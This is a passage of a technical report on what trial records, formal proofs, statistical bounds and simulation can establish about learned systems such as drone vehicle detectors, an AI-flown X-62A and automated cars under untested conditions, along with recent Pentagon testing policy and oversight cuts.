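# What testing, formal proof and statistical bounds can guarantee about learned systems beyond tested conditions

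## Three kinds of guarantee and what counts as an untested condition

A learned system has at least one component whose behavior its developers fitted to data instead of writing by hand. Examples include an airborne camera system that marks vehicles on the ground and a controller that steers an undersea robot using what it learned in practice runs. Armed forces that buy such systems want to know how they will behave in use, which always includes situations nobody tried beforehand. Engineers can support a claim about that behavior with the record of a trial, a mathematical proof, or a statistical bound calculated from a sample. Each depends on an assumption that links the cases someone examined to those nobody did. These assumptions differ a good deal in what they require of the world and in whether anyone can check them.

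In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, so a reviewer who wants to know what a braking program does when two sensors disagree can look for the line that handles the case. A neural network's code only specifies how to multiply and add numbers, and much the same code can be used to find vehicles or tumors. What the network does depends on the values of numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm compares the network's answers with the right ones on many examples and adjusts the parameters a little at a time to reduce the errors. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and these generally have no straightforward meaning in terms of the inputs and outputs. A reviewer therefore can't find out how the model handles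 a particular case by reading them. The same training data can also yield different models on different runs, which the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) tells testers to allow for.

Testers cannot try every possible input. The number of possible color images of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colors, has about 15 million digits. Ordinary programs can also have enormous input spaces, but their written rules divide the inputs into cases that a tester can go through. A network has no such list of cases, and a small change in the input can change its answer. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that includes several people from the Pentagon's AI office, concludes that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee how a modern learned model behaves. However, researchers have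 proved useful properties of some networks.

### A detector with no record in snow

Suppose a drone carries a detector that reports, for each image, whether a vehicle is present. An error is a wrong report in either direction. Testers draw 1,000 images at random from a season of flights in snowless months and compare the detector's reports with the truth. The figures are invented:

| Condition | Images | Errors | Error rate |
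|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Night | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Snow | 0 | none observed | unknown |
| All images | 1,000 | 29 | 2.9% |

Empty rows like this one occur in practice. *Nordic Vehicle Dataset (NVD)* (Mokayed, Sozos and colleagues, 2023) reports finding no earlier work on detecting vehicles in snow from real drone images. The researchers filmed 22 videos in northern Sweden, mostly over snow, and labeled 26,313 cars in 8,450 frames. They trained several common detectors on part of this material and tested them on the rest. One detector, YOLOv5s, found 33.7% of the cars, or 48.2% when the researchers added artificially varied copies of the training images. For comparison, they list a result of 97.2% for the same type of detector on drone images of parking lots.

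That gap is a reason not to fill the empty row with the daytime figure. It does not measure how snow affects a detector trained without it, because the Swedish detectors had snow in their training data and the two collections also differ in altitude, scenery and much else.

### Three forms of claim

*"It passed k of n trials."* For the detector, k is 971 and n is 1,000. This claim is about the past, and if the testers kept honest records, it is true without any further assumption. Operational tests produce claims of this form by trying the complete system, with its real users, under conditions that resemble its use as closely as the testers can manage. In the United States, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees such tests. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) describes it as the Pentagon's independent authority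 on whether new weapons work before they reach the field. The office has since taken all its public reports off its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*), which makes the records behind such claims harder for outsiders to examine.

A commander cares much more about how the detector performs on the next images than on those particular 1,000. *New Report*, published by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider supply of similar questions. NIST compared language models on a set of science questions and found that some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because it has to allow for luck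 in which questions the test contained. Similarly, the detector's 97.1% is its exact accuracy on the 1,000 images but an estimate of its accuracy on any others.

*"For every input in this region the property holds."* Here someone has proved a theorem. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the standard form for a network that sorts inputs into classes. With r for the size of the region, it reads:

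f(x) ≥ 0 for every x with ‖x − x\*‖ ≤ r

The starting point x\* is a particular image, such as a daytime photograph of a truck. The bars measure how far another image x is from it, for instance by the largest change at any pixel. The function f is the network's score for the answer it gave on x\*, minus its score for the competing answer. As long as f is at or above zero, the competing answer does not score higher than the original. If r is two brightness levels, the number of images in the region has millions of digits, and the theorem covers every one of them, although nobody has tried more than a handful. The theorem involves no probability. A tool that produces such theorems is sound if everything it reports as proved is true.

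The property proved here is that the detector's answer stays the same across the region. If the detector misses the truck in the original photograph, the proof establishes that it also misses the truck everywhere nearby, so a person still has to confirm that the answer on x\* is right. More generally, a proof needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, and the proof is only as useful as that specification.

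Proofs of this kind were one part of *Assured Autonomy*, a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The program aimed to establish provisionally at design time that vehicles with learned components were safe, then keep checking their safety during operation. One motive was the time and money needed for traditional testing. Neema's 2017 briefing on the program, also titled *Assured Autonomy*, cited a RAND Corporation report that put such testing at 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion.

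*"With confidence 1 − δ, the error rate on this population is at most ε."* A population, which statisticians also call the data distribution, is the source from which cases come, described by how often each kind of case occurs. For the detector it is the season's flights, about nine-tenths of them by day. The detector's error rate on those flights could still be above ε, because a random sample can turn out unusually easy, and δ limits how often this happens. With δ set at 5%, a standard calculation on 29 errors in 1,000 independent random images gives an ε of about 4%. If many teams each drew their own 1,000 images from those flights and repeated the calculation, at least 95% of them would get a true bound, but no team could tell from its own sample whether its bound was true.

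Neither the statistical bound nor the proof implies the other. The bound limits only the average failure rate, which can be below 4% over the whole population but 20% at night, because night images are scarce. It also does not rule out failure on any particular image. A proof rules out every failure of the specified kind inside its region, but the images close to one truck photograph may be a tiny share of what the drone will film.

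DARPA later sought mathematical guarantees about the capabilities of generative AI, which produces text or images. In its 2024 call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, the agency asked for methods that would use evaluation results to predict how a model performs in scenarios that were not evaluated, and stated that methods for guaranteeing capabilities did not yet exist.

### Five ways of being untested

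"Untested" can mean several things, and an assumption that handles one may be useless for another. The following terms distinguish these meanings.

| Term | What nobody has tried | Example with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| New draw | An unseen case from the same population that the testers sampled | One more image from the same season's flights |
| Specified region | Most members of a set of inputs or states that someone has described mathematically | Every image within two brightness levels of one photograph |
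| Changed mix | Familiar conditions in new proportions | Half the images come from night flights instead of a tenth |
| New condition | A condition absent from both the data and the mathematical description | The first flight over snow |
| Changed implementation | The same learned function on different hardware or software | The network moves from a laboratory computer to the drone's own chip |

A new draw is the easy case, provided everyone agrees on the population. The Swedish recordings show how that agreement can fail. In the breakdown given by Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Enhancing Vehicle Detection under Adverse Weather Conditions with Contrastive Learning*, all 8,450 labeled frames come from five videos. In the original division of the data, three of those videos supplied both the training frames and the frames used to check progress during training. Frames from one video can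 be near copies of each other, so although the collection is a large sample of frames from these flights, it is a sample of only five flights over northern Sweden. Li and colleagues also tried a stricter division, in which training, checking and final testing each used different videos.

To specify a region, someone has to be able to write it down. This is easy for brightness changes but much harder for snow, because no simple formula separates images with snow from those without.

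A changed mix and a new condition are both forms of distribution shift, which is any difference between the population that the testers sampled and the one that the system meets in use. They call for quite different treatment. Let w be the share of night images. If day images remain like the earlier day images and night images like the earlier night images, the detector's error rate is

(1 − w) × 1% + w × 20%

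With w at one-tenth, this sum gives the 2.9% in the test record. With day and night equally common, it gives 10.5%, more than three times as much, for the same detector. The rate cannot exceed 20%, which it reaches if every flight takes place at night. Researchers use this fact when they assume that an unfamiliar setting is a weighted blend of familiar ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the task is then to guard against the worst blend. The estimates still have to be good, and the 10.5% depends heavily on only 100 night images.

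The formula has no term for snow. Two detectors could give identical answers on every image without snow, while one is right on all snowy images and the other is wrong on all of them. Both would have produced 9 errors by day and 20 at night. No analysis of the 1,000 results can tell them apart, so the sample is compatible with any error rate in snow from zero to 100%. A narrower range requires evidence or assumptions from outside the sample, such as experience with similar detectors or a belief that snow alters images only slightly.

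The standard technical terms don't distinguish a new condition from a changed mix of tested ones. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) defines covariate shift as a change in the frequencies of the inputs while the probability of each answer given the input stays the same. In a label shift, the frequencies of the answers change while the inputs that go with each answer look as before. The paper's example is a disease that is more common at one hospital than at another but has the same symptoms at both. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) includes a standard illustration of covariate shift, in which a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night. Night is a new condition for that model. The detector in the example has already been tested on 100 night images, so more night flying only changes the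 mix. Both cases are called covariate shift, but an error rate can be calculated only for the second.

Snow may not be a pure covariate shift. A smooth pale mound beside a road is probably gravel in July but may well be a parked car in January. The probability of y given x would then change too, and a detector that had learned the summer relationship perfectly would be wrong in winter. Snow is also a range of conditions. Cover in the five labeled Swedish videos ranges from under 1 centimeter to between 5 and 10, and Li and colleagues treat such differences as shifts in their own right. Deep snow could therefore still be a new condition for a detector that was tested successfully over a light dusting.

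Procurement documents often use the term "operating envelope" for the stated range of conditions in which a system should work. Unlike a population, an envelope does not include how often each condition occurs. The detector can therefore stay inside an envelope of "day or night, no snow" while its error rate rises from 2.9% to 10.5%. An envelope of "all weather" would include a condition for which there is no evidence. Kapusta and colleagues define assurance as grounds for confidence in a system "while operating within its defined scope". Under this definition, someone must still set the boundary of that scope, and a person or device must detect when the system has crossed it.

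A changed implementation is a difference in the machine rather than the scene. Computers round numbers, and the order of additions and the number of digits kept affect the result, so the network that runs on a drone is not exactly the mathematical function that a verification tool analyzed. Szász and colleagues prove that a tool can be sound for that function and still fail to bound the deployed network's outputs. Trials and statistical bounds have the same problem if testers used a laboratory computer and the drone carries a compressed copy, which is why the Department of Defense manual tells evaluators to consider the effects of compressing or converting a model. This gap is relatively easy to examine because engineers can run the same images through both versions and compare the answers.

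Real deployments usually differ from the tested conditions in several ways at once. In the far north of Scandinavia, the sun stays below the horizon during the polar night, so nearly every flight in a first winter deployment there would be a night flight over snow, perhaps with a new chip on board. Suppose the detector then erred on 35% of images. We would expect about 20% from the higher share of night images alone. The other 15 points could come from the snow, the chip, an unlucky estimate from those 100 night images, or some combination, and we couldn't separate these causes using the overall error rate. Running the same winter images on the old computer would show how much the chip contributed. Measuring the snow's effect would require night flights over the same area after the snow had melted.

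## Trials in the field: what a record of passes and failures supports

Flying the same route again after the thaw costs money, so testers have to decide how many flights are enough. When each trial either succeeds or fails, a short calculation gives the answer using only the counts of successes and failures. The calculation is the same for a neural network, a parachute or a radio.

### From a clean record to a limit

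Suppose a system fails with probability p on every trial and no trial affects another. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)^n. With p at 5%, a run of 59 successes happens slightly less than 5% of the time. A team that plans 59 trials and sees no failure can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. For other values of n, the upper limit is the p that solves

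(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When n is large, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Supporting a bound on the failure rate that is ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials, and a single failure raises the number of trials needed by almost 60%.

| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
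|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The team has to fix the number of trials beforehand. Suppose it plans 59 trials, sees one failure, and then runs 34 more without a failure to reach the 93 in the last column. A system that fails 5% of the time would pass at either 59 or 93 trials in about 7.5% of cases, so the team can no longer claim 95% confidence.

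If k trials fail, the upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur 5% of the time. For the vehicle detector's 29 errors in 1,000 images, the limit is 3.9%. It is 1.7% for day images alone and 28% for night images, of which there are only 100. If day and night images became equally common, averaging these two limits would give just under 15%, compared with the simple estimate of 10.5%. Confidence in the averaged limit is only 90%, since either of the two limits could be wrong. The record rules out no error rate for snow, because n is zero and (1 − p)^0 equals 1 for any p below 1.

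### What the calculation takes for granted

The counts support a claim about future missions only if the trials resemble a random sample of those missions. (PAC bounds, discussed later, rest on the same assumption.) Testers seldom choose trials at random. They fly when a range is free and the weather allows it, so a range that closes in storms produces a record of good weather. Sometimes they pick hard cases, which probably makes the limit too pessimistic, but the counts don't show by how much. A team can partly check the resemblance by comparing its trials with logs of real missions, but only for conditions that were logged, and a new theater of operations has no logs yet.

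Independence is easier to examine. Suppose the detector's 1,000 images had come from 50 flights, 20 images from each. Errors would tend to cluster, because haze on one flight would affect many of its images. Survey statisticians handle this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per flight and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same flight, which a tester can estimate from the data. With ρ at 0.3 the divisor is 6.7, so the 1,000 images carry about as much information as 149 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 3.9% to about 6%. In an operational test, the natural unit is the mission, flown by a real crew. Fifty missions without a serious failure would support an upper limit of about 6% on the mission failure rate, regardless of how many images the drone recorded.

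The system must also stay the same. If developers retrain the network after trial 40, the next 19 trials test a different system, and the 59 together don't establish 95% reliability for either version. The developers may have good reasons, apart from the trial counts, to think the update is harmless. The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 accordingly requires test plans to identify what is changing in a system's performance and how the changes relate to earlier testing.

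### Failure rates too low to test

Civil aviation regulators expect failures that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. That is more than 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or more than 340 years for a fleet of 1,000.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) makes the classic argument that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software, because they would require an impractical amount of testing. The paper also examines two ways around the problem. The first is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the record of bugs that programmers have found and fixed, but these still require too much testing. The second is to use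 redundant programs. If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But the failures may not be independent, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and showing that two programs almost never fail together takes as much testing as showing that one program almost never fails. Two detectors trained on the same photographs, none of which show snow, seem even less likely to fail independently when it snows.

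Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, make the point with a prediction. Suppose an assessor starts out regarding all failure rates as equally plausible and then watches a system run for t hours without failing. The probability that it survives another s hours works out as

t / (t + s)

When s equals t, this is one half. After 10,000 hours without a failure, the assessor should expect an even chance of a failure in the next 10,000, which is far above one in a billion. An assessor with better prior information would get a better figure, but it would come mostly from that information.

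Testing can still settle less extreme claims. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that engineers can justify scientifically "relatively modest". A test program can readily check a limit of one missed vehicle in 50. The classic argument applies to rare catastrophes, such as an autonomous aircraft attacking its own side.

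### Evidence from outside the trials

Assessors usually know something before the first trial, such as how earlier versions performed or what an analysis of the design found. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with test results, but it requires a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify one. Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Peter Bishop and others have developed a less demanding method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor makes one or two limited statements about the failure rate, then uses the least favorable prior consistent with them.

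Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from an expert's claim about a failure probability and the expert's confidence in that claim. Say the expert is 99% confident that a component fails at most once in 100,000 uses. At worst, there is a 99% chance that it fails at exactly that rate and a 1% chance that it fails every time. The probability of failure on the next use is then about 1%, a thousand times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the expert's 1% doubt.

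Clean trials can reduce this doubt. Let θ be the expert's prior confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and let p be a less demanding level that the assessor wants to support. In the worst case, the favorable part of the expert's belief sits exactly at ε and the rest lies just above p. After n clean trials, the confidence that the failure rate is at most p is therefore at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

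An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the failure rate is no worse than one in 10,000 needs 830 clean trials to become 95% confident that it is no worse than one in 1,000. The table above, which uses no prior, requires 2,995. The table's 95% is how often the procedure gives a true limit, whereas the assessor's 95% is a degree of belief that depends on the initial 90% being justified.

At extremely low failure rates, the method agrees with the classic argument. Suppose an expert is 90% confident that a system fails at most once per 10 billion hours, and the system then runs for a million hours without a failure. The expert's confidence that it fails at most once per billion hours rises from 90% to about 90.01%. The testing adds almost nothing, so the case for such a system has to rest on the expert's reasons for the initial 90% confidence.

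The same approach can extend confidence to a new environment, given evidence that links it to the old one. Kizito Salako, Strigini and Zhao, in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (2021), study arguments that combine a record of safe operation elsewhere with a separate argument that the new system or setting is at least as safe. In a simple version, let c be the confidence, after testing, that the failure rate in the old environment is at most p, and let φ be the confidence that the rate in the new environment is no higher than in the old. Then the confidence that the failure rate in the new environment is at most p is at least c + φ − 1. If c is 95% and φ is 90%, this lower bound is 85%.

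For the detector, φ is the confidence that it errs no more often over snow than over the ground where testers flew it. More summer flights can raise c but don't change φ. Evidence for φ might come from earlier detectors of the same design flown in both summer and winter. The Swedish detectors did poorly even after training on snow, so few assessors would start with φ at 90%.

### Between the tested points

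Testers also have to say something about the altitudes, angles and light levels that fall between the ones they tried. In a designed experiment, they vary several factors together according to a plan that lets them separate the effects afterwards. They then fit a response model, which is an equation that predicts the failure rate from the settings. For altitude and darkness it might be

log odds of an error = a + b × altitude + c × night + d × altitude × night

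The odds are the error probability divided by the probability of no error, "night" is 1 at night and 0 by day, and the last term allows altitude to matter more in the dark. If the daytime error rate is 1% at 100 meters and 4% at 500, the model predicts 2% at 300 meters, where nobody flew. It also predicts 15% at 900 meters, but at that height a car may shrink to a few pixels and the true rate could be far worse. Both predictions assume that the log odds change linearly with altitude. A few flights at 300 meters would test this assumption between 100 and 500 meters, but testing it at 900 meters requires flights at that height.

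Such interpolation is harder to justify for learned systems. The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing lists sensitivity to small input changes among the factors that undermine generalizing from particular tests. A response model can partly tolerate this sensitivity because it predicts an average rate over many images, and that average may vary smoothly with altitude even when individual answers flip unpredictably. Snow is a harder problem because there were no flights over it. Adding a snow term to the model would not help, since its coefficient could take any value without changing how well the model fits the data.

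The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, still recommends designed experiments to get the most information from limited resources, combine data from separate tests and defend a judgment that testing was adequate. It also recommends supplementing live tests with simulation, because live testing in every combat scenario isn't feasible.

Combinatorial testing looks for failures that occur when particular conditions coincide. With four factors of three settings each, such as light, altitude, camera angle and terrain, there are 81 complete combinations but only 54 pairs of settings from different factors, and nine well-chosen trials cover every pair. This often works well for ordinary software, because many bugs appear whenever two or three particular settings meet. A learned detector may fail on only some of the images with a given pair of settings, so one success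 is weak evidence. By the formula above, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after a single clean trial is 95%. To lower the limit to 5% for each pair, testers would have to run the nine-trial plan 59 times, 531 trials in all, without a failure. Even then, the 95% confidence would apply to each pair's limit separately, not to all 54 together, and only for the plan's mix of other settings.

Coverage can also measure how far a new environment differs from an old one. Erin Lanus, Laura Freeman, Richard Kuhn and Raghu Kacker, in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (2021), propose counting the combinations that appear in the new data but not in the old. If the old data contain day and night over bare ground, and the new data contain those plus day and night over snow, then two of the four light-and-ground pairs in the new data are missing from the old. They illustrated the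 idea with an aircraft detector that they moved between satellite-image regions without retraining it. Such a count can show that a record doesn't apply, but converting it into an error rate would take evidence from many such moves. The count also includes the change to snow only if someone has listed snow as a factor.

### What the Pentagon's manual requires

Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, in force since December 9, 2024, sets the rules for operational tests of systems with AI components. It distinguishes four datasets. Developers train a model on a training set and tune it on a validation set from the same population. They share a test set with the testers so that both evaluate the model consistently. An independent test set has no items in common with the other three, and the developers never see it.

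Secrecy prevents a developer from fitting the model to the test, deliberately or by gradual adjustment. The manual also requires the independent set to be "operationally representative" and to contain both familiar samples and out-of-distribution ones, meaning examples unlike the training data. If testers put 300 snow images in that set, snow becomes a tested condition. The binomial calculation then applies to snow, provided the images resemble the snow the drone will meet, but not to sandstorms. No population exists of everything that might differ from the training data, so out-of-distribution samples can only represent the departures that someone chose. Pooling them with ordinary images can also mislead, because the overall score then depends on the proportions the testers chose. Reporting results separately for each condition avoids this.

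Testers must define criteria for whether a test was adequate. The manual's examples include how similar the test data are to the training data and how closely they match the operating environment, including whether they contain the combinations of features found there. These are sensible measures, but the manual sets no thresholds for them, and comparing test data with an environment requires data from that environment.

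The manual's most ambitious demand is that test organizations define the operational space and "develop the rationale for system performance across the full space". No finite record can cover the full space by itself, but the word "rationale" allows for response models, coverage measures and prior evidence that might fill the gaps. The manual doesn't explain how to judge a rationale. If a program defines its space as all weather, the testers need either snow images or independent grounds for expecting good performance in snow. Without either, the program should narrow the space.

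The manual does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to make sequences of choices by trial and error in a changing environment. It states that it will be updated when test procedures for both mature. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook also leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to future editions.

That update had not appeared by July 2026. The official list of manuals, *DoW Manuals & Publications* (DoW is the Department of War, the Defense Department's newer name), has entries as late as July 10, 2026, but shows no change to 5000.101. Further changes may be coming, since DOT&E announced in March that it would "reexamine and overhaul" test policy and manuals.

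### Dogfights with changing software

In the best-known American flight tests of learned control, part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program, agents trained by reinforcement learning flew the X-62A in simulated dogfights. The X-62A is a modified F-16 whose flight computers can run experimental control software. DARPA reported in April 2024 that the aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that period. In September 2023 an agent flew against a crewed F-16, first in defensive positions, then in offensive ones, and finally nose to nose, with the aircraft closing to within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the agent off, but never needed to during the dogfights.

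The flights showed for the first time that learned agents could fly a real fighter through close combat maneuvers under the supervision of safety pilots. They are much weaker evidence about the failure rate. Even if all 21 flights had been independent trials of one fixed system, with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be 13% per flight. But the software changed by an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Such quick revision was one of the program's achievements, but it is also a reason not to pool the flights as trials of a single system.

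The safety pilots were part of the system under test. A record without takeovers depends on both how the agent flew and what those pilots would tolerate, so it doesn't transfer directly to an aircraft with nobody on board. DARPA withheld who won, so the public record contains no success rate for the fighting.

### Thirty days to test a model

Policy now limits the time available for testing generative AI. The Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), a January memorandum from the secretary, calls for an arrangement with vendors that lets the department deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. It lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers", and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The memorandum argues that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment",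 and that continuous field experiments will bring feedback within days.

The number of trials that fit into 30 days depends on their kind. A computer can put 3,000 recorded questions to a model in an afternoon, and if the model made no errors, the upper limit on its failure rate for similar questions would be about one in 1,000. Realistic exercises with military staff are slower. A unit that ran four a day would complete 120, and if all succeeded, the upper limit would be about 2.5%. The count starts again with each new model. Early access from the vendor and testing after deployment would help, but field use adds to the record only if someone finds out which answers were wrong. The memorandum's measures of success are usage and mission impact.

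Small failure rates matter at high volume. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model, through a targeting system called Maven, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran. If 59 clean exercises were the only evidence for such a system, they could not rule out a failure rate of nearly 5%, or almost 50 targets in that first day. Kane and Chaudhry argue that compressing evaluation into 30 days is self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust and bypass a model whose failures nobody has identified.

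The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, calls for the most advanced models available "without delay" and also requires testing. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Taken literally, this makes robustness a claim about new conditions, which a record of trials cannot support without further assumptions. The memorandum gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard test methods for review.

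The office that checks operational tests has shrunk. In May 2025 the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) ordered cuts to functions it called redundant and not required by law. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors, the office's authorized civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. Other sources give different starting counts. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 94 staff, including military personnel, and a lawmakers' letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) put the civilian posts at 126. The office oversaw 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025.

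These cuts reduce independent scrutiny of whether a sample resembles real use, whether the trials were independent and which version of the system was tested. They don't directly reduce the number of trials, because the armed services' own test agencies run them. Officers at the office told GAO that they had been assigned more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. A halted support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

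Oversight is weakest for programs on a faster acquisition route called the middle tier. The office's list included 15 of roughly 110 such efforts as of February 2026, according to the letter from the Office of Senator Warren. That month, the Pentagon's separate office for responsible AI had filled three of its 10 authorized positions, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports. By then the department had counted 378 uses of AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026.

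## Simulated trials and automated searches for failures

Simulators can run thousands of trials overnight without hurting anyone. Testers use them for conditions that are too rare, dangerous or expensive to arrange in the field, such as a storm or a child running in front of a car. Testers can also let a program choose the conditions. *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (Cho and Behl, 2020) describes a program trained to make a simulated car fail. The program learned to set dense fog, which disabled the car's perception software and stopped the car in the middle of its drive.

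For the vehicle detector, a simulator could fill the empty snow row with any number of images, but they would show snow as a programmer or an image generator rendered it. The resulting error rate would apply to real snow only if the rendering reproduced whatever features of snow cause the detector to make errors.

### Making rare events common

Even a fast simulator is slow at finding very rare failures. Suppose that in a simulated city, another driver runs a red light at one crossing in 10,000, and an automated car crashes in a tenth of these cases and never otherwise. A tester who simulates ordinary traffic will then see one crash per 100,000 simulated crossings on average.

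Importance sampling makes the dangerous events more common and then corrects for having done so. Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered test. Each crash counts as a weight instead of as 1:

w(x) = P(x) / q(x)

The estimated crash rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of simulations. If the tester makes a driver run the red light in half of the simulations, the weight of each resulting crash is 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. A thousand simulations will include about 500 drivers who run the light and 50 crashes. The estimate is then 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, which equals the true rate of one in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need more than 5 million simulations for the same precision.

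The estimate is right on average only if q is above zero for every scenario that could end in a crash. A tester who never simulates a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus will miss all the crashes that start that way. If q makes some dangerous scenarios possible but extremely unlikely, most estimates will be too low.

The estimate also depends on P being accurate, and the simulated runs don't check whether it is. If real drivers run the light at one crossing in 1,000, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate, and adding more runs won't correct the error. The problem is worst for new conditions. A traffic model built entirely from clear-weather recordings gives every snowy scenario a probability of zero, so even a thousand simulated crashes in snow would add nothing to the estimated crash rate.

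### Automated vehicles in dangerous traffic

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, applied importance sampling to whole stretches of driving. Each scenario is a long sequence of maneuvers by many vehicles, and nobody could choose a good q for it by hand. They therefore trained a neural network to decide when a nearby vehicle should do something dangerous, such as cutting in. Most moments of ordinary driving contain no useful information about crashes, so the team removed those moments from the training data. In one demonstration, this eliminated 99.3% of the time steps.

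On a simulated two-lane highway, estimating a car's crash rate to within about 30% took 190 million tests of 400 meters each in ordinary simulated traffic, but only 91,000 on average with the trained vehicles, about 2,100 times fewer. The car crashed in about 3 in 1,000 of the tests with the trained vehicles and 1.6 in 10 million of the ordinary ones. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed. Another way of training the network produced estimates that were too low, which the researchers could see because they had also run 234 million ordinary tests. Most users of an accelerated method won't have that comparison.

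They then drove a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. Reaching the same precision took about 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million on each without the acceleration. By the binomial calculation, 156 ordinary trials without a crash would support an upper limit of about 2% on the crash rate. The accelerated tests can support a far lower limit because the traffic model adds information about how rarely real drivers do such dangerous things.

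Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean that their method has the same expected result as ordinary simulated traffic, which may not match traffic on real roads. Their scenarios varied the other vehicles and the road layout but not the weather, and they suggest that adding weather would require collecting large amounts of real driving data.

Some of the same researchers later checked the traffic model against accident records. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that their simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The simulated mix of crash types also resembled Ann Arbor's. They then ran Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program, through about 3,500 laps of a simulated town. The program's estimated crash rate was 3.01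 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

That verdict doesn't require a very accurate simulator. Even if the simulator overstated Autoware's crash rate tenfold, the program would still be about 100 times worse than a human driver. Showing that another car was twice as safe as a human would require a much more accurate simulator. The match with the accident records also supports only the simulation of how people drive among other people, who may behave differently around an automated car. The team bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave the program the true position of every object, so the crash rate doesn't include the effect of perception errors. A test like this would provide no evidence about the vehicle detector, which only does perception. The conditions were also limited to daytime in sunny or cloudy weather.

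Other recent work tries to improve the estimates of scenario probabilities or do without them. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes existing simulated crashes as biased in driver behavior, vehicle motion and the frequency of different situations, and uses records of real crashes to guide the simulation. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes measuring the volume of the set of dangerous scenarios without considering how likely each one is, which requires no large collection of traffic data. But the crash rate weights each dangerous scenario by its probability, so two cars with equal volumes can have very different crash rates.

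### Searching for the likeliest failure

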